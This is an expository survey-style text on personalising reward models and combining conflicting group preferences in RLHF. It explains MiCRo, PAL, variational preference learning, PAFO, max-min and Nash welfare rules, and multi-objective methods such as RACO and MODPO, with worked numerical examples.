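Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same pair of answers. One group picks the first answer 90% of the time, and the other picks it 10% of the time. A reward model that takes only the answers as input must make one prediction for everybody, and its best prediction is 50%. Its average logistic loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 per comparison, no better than guessing. A model that also takes the group as input can predict 90% for one group and 10% for the other, which lowers the loss to −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325. The remaining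 loss comes from inconsistency within each group.

When the groups differ in size, a shared model fits the smaller one worse. If 80% of raters belong to the first group, the best shared prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The majority's loss rises only from 0.325 to 0.41, but the minority's rises to 1.24, far worse than if the model had predicted 50%.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that each comparison comes from one of several subgroups, that every subgroup has at least some minimum share on every prompt, and that each subgroup follows the Bradley–Terry model with its own reward function. Under these assumptions, no single reward function, however flexible, can reduce the loss below a certain bound, which rises as the subgroups' preferences diverge. The bound cannot exceed 0.693, because a model that gives every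 answer the same score always achieves that loss.

A lower loss doesn't always lead to a better answer. If two groups picked the first answer 95% and 55% of the time, knowing the group would improve the predictions, but most people in both groups would still prefer the first answer. Separate rewards change what a policy should write only where people prefer different answers.

### Mixtures that read the context

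MiCRo is the earlier mixture model that PRISM's reward model narrowly beat. It also starts from ordinary comparisons and combines small scorers on top of a fixed model, but each scorer, or "head", gives an answer a single score instead of a distribution. The router reads the prompt x and assigns each head k a weight f_k(x), with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted probability that the winner wins is the weighted average of the heads' predictions:

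P(y_w beats y_l | x) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l))

Training raises this probability for the recorded choices, while an extra term discourages the router from giving one head all the weight.

The heads are unlabelled at this point, so the router can't yet match them to a user's needs. Shen and colleagues train it with 50 comparisons per criterion, each accompanied by a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour. For each comparison, an algorithm called Hedge gives more weight to the heads that predicted the user's choice well. If two heads start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the response the user chose, Hedge at its simplest setting multiplies each weight by its head's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25. The router then learns to produce such weights from the prompt and description, so a new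 user needs to supply only a description and no comparisons.

MiCRo's 16-point lead over a single reward model on RPR came mostly from criteria that the single model handled badly. The single model did well on humour (88%) and storytelling (84%) but picked the more scientifically rigorous answer only 33% of the time. MiCRo scored 81% on rigour and 75% on storytelling. When Shen and colleagues trained both models on a general collection of 700,000 comparisons, instead of on RPR pairs chosen because the criteria conflicted, MiCRo averaged 81.1% on RPR and the single model 80.0%.

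A few example choices can be more informative than a description. When Shen and colleagues used 16 labelled test comparisons per criterion to weight the same heads, accuracy on RPR rose from 82.2% to 89.7%. On HelpSteer2, accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than with the router.

Each "user" in these tests is a rating criterion applied consistently. A real person may care about rigour in one conversation and humour in the next, and may not describe either preference accurately. Shen and colleagues warn that a head trained without supervision could learn a harmful preference, so developers need to check what each head has learned.

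### Ideal points in a shared space

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models people instead of criteria. It builds on the ideal point model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, in which each person has a favourite point in a space of options and prefers options closer to it.

PAL needs comparisons labelled with an identifier for each rater. From everyone's data together, it learns a function f that maps prompts and answers into a shared space, along with a small number K of prototype points. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and they are the only part of the model that differs between people. In the version called PAL-A, a person with ideal point a prefers y₁ to y₂ more strongly the larger this difference is:

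‖f(x, y₂) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x, y₁) − f(a)‖²

Suppose summaries differ only in length, the prototypes are 20 and 100 words, and someone has weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Their ideal length is 80 words, so they prefer a 70-word summary, which is 10 words off, to a 110-word summary, which is 30 words off. PAL-B replaces the prototype points with functions of the prompt, so the same person can want different things from different requests. The person's mixture of these functions gives a direction for each prompt, and PAL-B scores an answer by how closely the answer's position matches that direction.

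For a new person, PAL keeps the shared parts fixed and learns only that person's K weights. Chen and colleagues tested this on a version of Reddit TL;DR with simulated raters, most of whom prefer longer summaries while the rest prefer shorter ones. PAL-B used two prototypes and 10 comparisons from each new person.

| Model | Accuracy for people in the training data | Accuracy for new people |
|---|---|---|
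| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, language model fixed | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Personalised DPO treats all newcomers alike, so its low score for them mainly shows that having a few choices from each person helps. With 20 comparisons from each newcomer, PAL did about as well for them as for people in its training data. But it only had to learn whether each person preferred long or short summaries, which is one of the easiest preferences to infer.

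Chen and colleagues also prove that sharing prototypes can reduce the number of comparisons each person must provide. For a simplified, linear form of PAL-A, the number needed grows with K rather than D, the number of dimensions in the language model's representation. This requires training data from at least on the order of D² people, or about a million people for 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants.

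PAL can't represent anyone whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. In the length example, PAL assigns a person who wants 150-word summaries an ideal length of at most 100 words, so it would wrongly predict that they prefer 100 words to 140. Collecting more choices from them would not help unless the developer also added or moved a prototype.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's preferences between generated images, PAL scored 70.5% and the previous best model 68.0%. This is little evidence that PAL captures personal taste, because Chen and colleagues found that it could beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, which makes everyone's ideal the same. They suspect that strict rating instructions had removed much of the variety in people's choices. When they added artificial tastes for red or blue colour filters, PAL reached 95.2% and a shared reward model 75.4%.

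### Inferring a hidden variable from past choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning, which trains an encoder network to summarise several of a person's choices as a vector z. The reward model then scores an answer as r(x, y, z), so it can score the same answer differently for different people without new weights for each person.

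A language model first turns each compared answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. The encoder combines these with the person's choices and outputs a mean and variance for each component of z, because a few choices leave some uncertainty about what the person wants. Training draws a z from this distribution and maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − λ · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ N(0, I))

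Here q is the encoder's distribution, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices. The second keeps the encoder from giving each person an arbitrary code that would be useless for new people. After training, a new person answers two to eight survey questions and the encoder produces their z without retraining.

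Poddar and colleagues built two kinds of test data. In Pets, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the middle two. In UltraFeedback-P, each simulated user ranks answers by one of the ratings in UltraFeedback, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed, so a model that gives each answer the same score for every user has little chance of doing well.

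| Reward model | Pets, disputed pairs | Two user types, GPT-2 | Four user types, GPT-2 | Two user types, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Distributional preference learning, which outputs a spread | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The gain over a single score falls from 25 percentage points with two user types to 8 with four. The survey questions also came from a small fixed pool of 100 items for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama-2. Poddar and colleagues hope later versions can learn from ordinary conversation instead.

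The learned reward scores can range much more widely for one z than for another, so some people would dominate policy training. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with a personal Borda count, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved performance in simulated robot tasks, where choosing the most informative survey questions also halved the number a user had to answer.

Training can also produce a reward model that ignores z. The penalty is smallest when z carries no information, and the model can often predict preferences passably from the text of the two answers alone. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on UltraFeedback-P the encoder placed all user types in one indistinct cluster, so the reward model in effect went back to a single score for all users. This happened even on the simple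 Pets data with Llama-3.1-8B, but not with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Kim and Kim diagnose the failure by swapping the winner and loser in every comparison a person made, which creates an imaginary person with opposite preferences. A working encoder gives this opposite person roughly the negative of the original mean and the same variance, while a failed encoder gives both people the same z. To fix the failure, they add this mirror pattern to the training objective and use a more flexible distribution for z, and they report less collapse and better predictions. A developer can run the swap test on any such model before relying on it for personalisation.

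### Building a reward through conversation

These methods all assume that people already know what they prefer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) instead helps people work out their preferences. A participant names a value, such as respectful behaviour, and the system shows a varied set of examples. The participant says whether each one is respectful and why. A language model then suggests which features the participant seems to be using and which others might matter, and the participant accepts or rejects each suggestion. If this changes their view, they revisit the examples. Finally, the system asks about the case it is least sure of.

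The finished conversation serves as the reward model. To judge a new case, GPT-3.5 reads the whole conversation and a description of the case, and the system compares the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigns to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". No parameters change, and adapting to a new person takes one conversation instead of a set number of comparisons.

In two studies, Blair and colleagues asked 21 people to judge whether an agent in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully, and nine people to decide what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The table compares the reflective conversation with a similar method that collected explanations without the dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels from each person. The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

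| Reward model | Orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the evidence from nine people is weak. Whether personal networks did better than a shared one depended on how much people disagreed. Participants' definitions of respect varied widely, with only one pair using exactly the same set of features, and the shared network did no better than chance in that study. On the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, the shared network nearly matched the personal ones, and both easily beat the conversation.

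The conversation needs few examples, but it takes longer than labelling 30 cases would. It took 16 minutes on average in the orchard study and 18 in the driving study. At participants' pace, the labelling would have taken about eight and seven minutes, respectively.

Several participants changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. This may mean that they understood their own values better, or that the language model's suggestions had swayed them. Checking the reward model against labels they gave straight after the conversation can't show which happened. The studies also concerned the behaviour of simulated agents, so the results may not apply to chatbot answers.

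### How small groups fare

Personalising a reward model can still leave a small group badly served, because the model's shared parts learn mostly from common preferences. One response is to train a separate reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) do this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, using a method they call Preference-Aware RLHF. They sort raters into three clusters based on the text and length of the answers each rater preferred, so the method doesn't need group labels.

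The test used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

| Group, as the paper labels it | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
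| Other minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The result shows that separating the groups can help when tastes conflict, but it is little evidence of how minorities would fare, because all three groups had 20 raters. The shared model did worse than a coin toss, which makes it a poor baseline. The group that had been served best also became the one served worst. The test set was a quarter of the raters, or roughly 80 comparisons per group if they were evenly divided. Each group's accuracy could then be off by about 10 points either way, so the narrower gap may be due to chance.

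*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of unequal size. On PersonalLLM, it defines the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among the other users. On DSP, three minority types make up 5% of users each, and two common types make up 25% and 60%. It found that the accuracy of three personalised methods depended heavily on how common a user's preferences were.

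A developer could continue training the model on minority data alone, but this harms everyone else. On DSP, it raised minority accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% while cutting majority accuracy from 78.4% to 49.4%. PAFO tries to keep the benefit without the damage:

1. Train a personalised reward model on all the data. This serves as the specialist for the majority.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons.
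3. Start a final model, the student, from one of the minority specialists. For each comparison, take the specialist for the rater's group and calculate how strongly it favours the chosen answer.
4. Train the student to match that probability as well as the recorded choice.

The student's inputs are a learned code for the user and some of the user's past choices, but never a group label, so a developer needs to know the groups only during training. The specialist's probability is more informative than the choice alone because it distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one.

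| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personalised model from step 1 | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same model, minority data weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

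PAFO is a Pareto improvement over the model from step 1, meaning it makes at least one group better off and none worse off. On DSP, most of the gain over Bradley–Terry is already present in the step 1 model and comes from adding the user's code and history. PAFO's own steps add about 5 points for minorities on each dataset. Variational preference learning also has access to personal information but does slightly worse than Bradley–Terry for both groups, so performance depends heavily on how a model uses that information. Even with PAFO, minority users in PersonalLLM remain 16 points behind the majority.

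### When the fault lies in policy training

Even when personal rewards are accurate, policy training can use them in a way that serves some people better than others. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, trace one such problem to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt (the "group" in the name refers to these answers, not to people). Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

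Wang, Peters and colleagues argue that this normalisation treats rewards from different users as interchangeable and favours common preferences. In their equations, however, a batch contains answers to one prompt for one type of user, so GRPO doesn't directly average over users. What it loses is each user group's history. Suppose answers for one group have had an average reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Two batches of four answers might then look like this:

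| Rewards in the batch | GRPO advantages | Personalised GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 | −0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 |
| 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 |

GRPO treats the batches identically, although every answer in the lower row is unusually good for this group. Personalised GRPO subtracts the group's historical average reward and divides by its historical standard deviation, so training reinforces all four answers. This compares each group with its own past rewards, so a group that is hard to please no longer looks like a failure next to one that is easy to please. However, an easy prompt can also produce high rewards, and training may then reinforce ordinary answers.

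In the main test, Qwen3-8B predicted which film a person would watch next. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7% with the method, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters of users narrowed only from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate, at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points. When the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, the benefit disappeared, so the method depends on finding groups that really differ. Tests on writing reviews and describing music mostly showed small improvements in similarity to reference texts.

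### Should a reward model be personal?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training for an average user who may not exist. A few thousand annotators set the standard for billions of people. If 60% of those annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model becomes direct for everybody. A user with minority preferences on length, formality and technical depth gets answers that fit poorly on all three. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement because a model that adapts to an expert need not become worse for a beginner. The PAFO experiments suggest that this is achievable but not automatic, because training for a minority can make the model much worse for the majority.

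Most people will never label hundreds of answers, so a personal reward model has to learn from little data. Gârbacea argues that a developer can store a small set of extra parameters for each user and learn from a few examples, and PAL's results with 10 comparisons support this. But PAL was tested on two simulated tastes that differed only in preferred answer length, and variational preference learning did much worse with four types of user than with two. The driving study also shows that pooling data does little harm when people mostly agree. A sensible system would start new users on the shared model and move away from it only as their choices justify it.

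**Unstable preferences.** In the small retest described earlier, people made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. This is the figure we would see if everyone had a firm view but accidentally chose against it 20% of the time. Poddar and colleagues found that their method still beat a shared model when they reversed 25% of a new user's answers, so personalisation can still help despite random errors. However, their training data had no such errors, and real changes of mind aren't random. Gârbacea proposes treating tastes in style and level of expertise as fairly stable, while letting urgency or the amount of detail someone wants vary with the situation. Existing datasets rarely follow people long enough to show whether a model can tell stable preferences from those that vary.

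**Echo chambers.** A model that learns what a person likes to hear can keep telling them that. It might also learn which arguments persuade them, or infer their politics or health from harmless-looking choices. Gârbacea accepts these dangers but notes that a shared model can also narrow opinion, citing research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea's proposed safeguards include deliberate exposure to other views and a right to inspect, correct and delete a learned profile. Wang, Peters and colleagues add that people should be able to see which preference group a system has put them in, and to leave it. These measures would help people who notice a problem, but people in an echo chamber have difficulty noticing it.

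Gârbacea would let a model adapt its tone, length, format and technical level freely, but adapt to personal values only with safeguards. Facts, safety information and anything that could harm other people should stay the same for all users. For example, a reward model shouldn't favour complete instructions for becoming a serial killer, even for a user who prefers them. This boundary still allows much personalisation, since raters often disagree over length and format, but it doesn't settle disputes over when to refuse a request.

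People will also disagree about where the boundary belongs, for example whether a question about disciplining a pet concerns style, values or harm to others. Users can't each decide this alone if the rule is meant to protect someone else. Gârbacea suggests settling such cases through open deliberation, with a way to contest the result. Personal reward models therefore leave fewer questions that need a collective answer, but the developer still has to combine conflicting preferences on those.

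## Training one model on several rewards at once

A developer may have a reward model for each preference source but need a single policy, because everyone must get the same answer or because nobody knows which group a user belongs to. The developer then has to decide how to combine the rewards into one goal and how to train towards it without ruining one objective to improve another.

### Three goals for a shared policy

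Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe the choice with a welfare function. Let V_m be the average reward that source m gets from the policy. A welfare function turns the values V₁ to V_M into one number, and they study three:

- The average of the values, which can also give the sources unequal weights.
- The lowest value, so that only the worst-off source counts.
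- Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the values, named after the mathematician John Nash.

All three belong to one family:

W_α = ((V₁^α + … + V_M^α) / M)^(1/α)

Setting α to 1 gives the average. The formula approaches Nash welfare as α approaches 0, and the lowest value as α falls towards minus infinity. Lowering α therefore gives more weight to whoever has least.

Zhong and colleagues give an example with three answers. Half the people value them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. The middle answer is the obvious compromise, but all three have an average value of ½, so averaging gives no reason to choose it. Maximising either Nash welfare or the lowest value does lead to the middle answer. However, both rules judge a policy by each group's average reward, so a coin toss between the two extreme answers would score as well as the compromise. Zhong and colleagues exclude this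 case by considering only policies that always give the same answer to a prompt.

The rewards are estimates, and some are based on few comparisons. Zhong and colleagues therefore score each candidate policy using the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. They prove that the loss of welfare shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per source, provided the data cover the kinds of answer the best policy would give.

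### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a language model for whichever group currently fares worst. The objective is

max over π of [min over u of E[r_u(x, y)]] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward function of group u. In each round, the algorithm estimates the policy's average reward for every group and picks the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward. When another group becomes the worst off, training switches to that one.

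The method doesn't require group labels, but it does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

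Suppose one reward model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to a person's three choices, and another gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The products are 0.288 and 0.252, so the person joins the first model's group, even though that model gives the third choice a probability of only 0.4.

To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play 60 annotators, split evenly between two groups with opposed preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original's. The table shows the results for one of three pairs of groups.

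| Reward used in training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min over two rewards | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The max-min policy appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained 8 percentage points in this pair but only 2 or 3 in the other two. The test used 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Much of the second group's disadvantage in the bottom row came from its small share of the data.

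### Why comparisons point to a weighted sum

To find the worst-off group, the algorithm must compare rewards between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards can change which group appears worst off without changing anyone's choices. Suppose the first answer has a reward of 4 for group A and 1 for group B, and the second has a reward of 2 for both. B appears worst off under the first answer, but adding 5 to each of B's rewards makes A appear worst off instead. B still prefers the second answer by 1 unit and, under the Bradley–Terry model, still picks it 73% of the time.

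| Rule | First answer | Second answer | First answer, B plus 5 | Second answer, B plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Nash welfare | 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The max-min rule switches from the second answer to the first. Nash welfare goes from a tie to ranking the first answer higher. The first answer's average is half a unit higher both times.

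Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues generalises this. It states that a rule for combining rewards gives a result independent of such constants only if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a fixed number. The proof is short. Let r(y) be the list of all groups' rewards for answer y, and let f be the rule that turns this list into one reward. The best policy depends on f only through differences between answers, so adding any list of constants c must leave those differences alone:

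f(r(y₂) + c) − f(r(y₁) + c) = f(r(y₂)) − f(r(y₁))

The difference f(r(y₂)) − f(r(y₁)) can therefore depend only on r(y₂) − r(y₁), so we can write it as ψ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)). Setting the first answer's rewards to zero gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Moving from zero to r and then by Δ must give the same result as moving directly to r + Δ, so ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ). If f is continuous, only linear functions ψ satisfy this equation, so f must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus f(0). An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would rank the answers in the same order but would change how strongly the policy favours the best one.

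The proposition does not specify the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally because valuing some people more than others needs a strong justification.

### The egalitarian reply

A defender of max-min can answer that the proposition describes what comparisons measure, not what is fair, and that a developer who cares about the worst-off person should collect better data if the existing data don't show who that is. Shirali and colleagues concede part of this. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

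The average also depends on an assumption that comparisons can't verify. Shirali and colleagues assume that people of every type choose equally consistently when their preferences are equally strong. A person who prefers an answer by Δ units chooses it with probability σ(κΔ), where κ measures how closely their choices follow their utilities. If κ is 1 for group A but ⅓ for group B, B's 73% reflects a preference of 3 units instead of 1. B's loss from the first answer then exceeds A's gain of 2 units, so the average favours the second answer. Averaging therefore requires a common unit of utility across groups, and max-min also requires a common zero point.

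Threshold judgements like those described earlier could supply both, as long as "good enough" means the same to every group. A developer could also measure each group's gain over the reference model. If the reference model's answer is worth 0 to both groups, the gains equal the original rewards. Adding 5 to all of B's rewards also adds 5 to the value of the reference answer, so the gains stay the same and max-min chooses the second answer with or without the change. This is consistent with the proposition, which covers only rules that score an answer using that answer's rewards alone. But the result now depends on the reference answer. If it were worth 1 to A and −1 to B, the gains would be 3 and 2 from the first answer and 1 and 3 from the second, and max-min would choose the first.

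Nash's original bargaining solution multiplies the gains that each party makes over what it would get without an agreement. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists scale invariance among the solution's defining properties. Multiplying all of one group's gains by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves their order unchanged, so the groups don't need a common unit either. The drawback is that a group with a good fallback has an advantage. If the reference answer is worth nothing to anyone, both products in the example are 4. If it is already worth 1 to A, the products become 3 and 2, and the solution selects A's favourite.

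Zhong and colleagues use Nash welfare without a fallback. They add the same constant C₀ to every reward to keep the values positive, and acknowledge that different constants can produce different best policies. In the example, (4 + C₀)(1 + C₀) exceeds (2 + C₀)² by exactly C₀, so any positive constant breaks the tie in favour of the first answer. As C₀ grows, the ranking of policies by Nash welfare becomes closer to their ranking by average reward.

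A developer who chooses one of these rules therefore also chooses whom the policy will favour. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the welfare function, and that groups who know the rule may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

### When gradients conflict

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. The gradient g_i of objective i's loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the other way. If the parameters move a small distance against some direction d, loss i falls at a rate of g_i · d, so objective i gets worse when g_i · d is negative.

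The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their gradients. In a model with only two parameters, for example, two losses might have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6).

| Weights | Direction d | Improvement on objective 1 | Improvement on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.64, 0.12) | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.10, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Equal weights improve both objectives. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the second one worse, even though the developer gave it some importance and another step would improve both. Both improve only if the first weight is between 0.44 and 0.56. The step taken with uneven weights still lowers the weighted total fastest, so it is what the developer asked for. But repeated steps of this kind can gradually weaken an ability that the model could have kept.

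*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes this interference between basic requirements such as accuracy and preferences such as user interest. It limits updates to directions that interfere little with the basic requirements. A stricter method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, looks for steps that harm no objective, but it can end at a trade-off unrelated to the developer's weights. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) argues that avoiding conflict this rigidly makes training stall. Its method accepts a temporary loss on one preference if the "dominant coalition" of the others gains significantly. That seems reasonable for criteria such as length and humour, but if the objectives represent groups of people, the temporary losses could keep falling on the same minority.

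### A clipped correction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for a middle course. Their method, RACO, needs comparisons labelled separately for each objective but no reward models. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of the DPO loss for each objective, and their weighted sum g₀ = Σ w_i g_i.
2. Find correction weights p_i, which are non-negative and add up to 1, that minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ p_i g_i. The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
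3. Clip the correction by lowering any p_i that exceeds the developer's weight w_i to w_i.
4. Add to g₀ a vector of length c‖g₀‖ in the direction of the clipped mixture, and move the parameters against the result.

Without the clipping, this is an existing method called conflict-averse gradient descent. Step 2 finds the correction that most helps whichever objective would gain least. With the gradients from the previous example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and c = 0.8, the correction weights are 0.36 and 0.64. Clipping lowers the second from 0.64 to 0.4.

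| Update | Improvement on objective 1 | Improvement on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| With unclipped correction | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| With clipped correction | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The clipped correction helps both objectives and still favours the first, as the developer wanted, whereas the unclipped one treats them equally. But RACO doesn't guarantee that every step helps every objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 0.4, the correction only slows the second objective's decline, from a rate of 0.44 to 0.18. Clipping makes no difference in that case, because the whole correction already points along g₂.

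Chen, Li and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, any point that training converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the weighted gradients sum to zero. Such a point is by definition Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step would improve all objectives at once. Plain weighted training is also meant to reach points of this kind, so any advantage over it must come from the path training takes, which can lead to a better one of the many such points in a large network. A second theorem shows that with two objectives, the guaranteed reduction in the weighted loss is at least as large for each clipped step as for the unclipped step.

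The researchers tested RACO on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They compared it with DPO on a weighted sum of losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. When they varied the weights on quality and conciseness in Reddit summaries, RACO achieved the best trade-offs on both models used in that test. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality of Llama's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise.

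In 60% of the summary pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality and conciseness favoured opposite choices. No method can satisfy both objectives on such a pair, and a weight of 0.8 on quality has the same effect there as a vote that splits 80–20. The researchers' scores for quality and conciseness add up to exactly 1 on each of these pairs, so both averages can rise together only through gains on the pairs where the objectives agree. RACO helps the model learn more from those pairs while it resolves the conflict on the others.

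In the safety test, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with each baseline's, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons across four models. With equal weights, its win rate fell slightly below 50% in three of eight sets of comparisons, and with a weight of 0.2 it won only 43% against one baseline on the Qwen3 base model. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that the baselines then gained a little harmlessness by giving up much more helpfulness. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, on which a result within about 11 points of 50% could be due to chance.

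### Other ways to reach a weighted trade-off

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, extends the derivation of DPO to a weighted sum. If the policy should maximise w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, the best policy satisfies

w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Solving for r₁ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons made under the first criterion gives the loss

−log σ((h − w₂(r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l))) / w₁)

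where h is the reward gap between winner and loser that the policy implies. Suppose the complete answer to the question about becoming a serial killer leads by 2 units on helpfulness and trails by 6 on harmlessness. With equal weights, training moves h towards ½ × 2 − ½ × 6 = −2, so the policy learns to avoid the answer that won the helpfulness comparison. MODPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it needs a reward model for every objective except one and a new training run for each set of weights.

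The relabelling method of Shirali and colleagues, described earlier, lets ordinary DPO learn from the average of the personal rewards. Unknown constants cancel because each label depends only on the difference in reward between two answers. In the earlier example of summary length, the average reward for short is a third of a unit higher than for medium. If the developer labels short as the winner with probability σ(⅓), it wins 58% of the relabelled comparisons, up from 49.7% of the original ones. Always labelling short as the winner would preserve the correct order but overstate the difference in reward.

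A developer who wants to offer many different trade-offs faces a cost problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that a separate policy for each set of weights requires one training run per set, and there may be far more sets than objectives. The alternative is to train one specialist per objective and mix them later. There is an exact formula for this if every specialist has the same reference model and the same β. The best policy for a weighted reward is proportional to π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β). When the weights add up to 1, this equals a weighted geometric mean of the specialists:

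π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂

Suppose the helpful specialist gives the complete answer about serial killers 95% of the time and refuses otherwise, while the harmless specialist gives it 1% of the time. An equal mixture using the geometric mean gives it about 30% of the time, compared with 48% from choosing a specialist at random, because the geometric mean gives more weight to a firm refusal.

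The formula applies to complete answers, which are too numerous for their probabilities to be enumerated, so practical methods approximate it. Reward soups averages the specialists' parameters, while MOD combines their outputs during generation. *MPO* (2025) also mixes existing policies after training. Another approach includes the reward weights in the policy's input, so that one model can serve any user's choice of weights.

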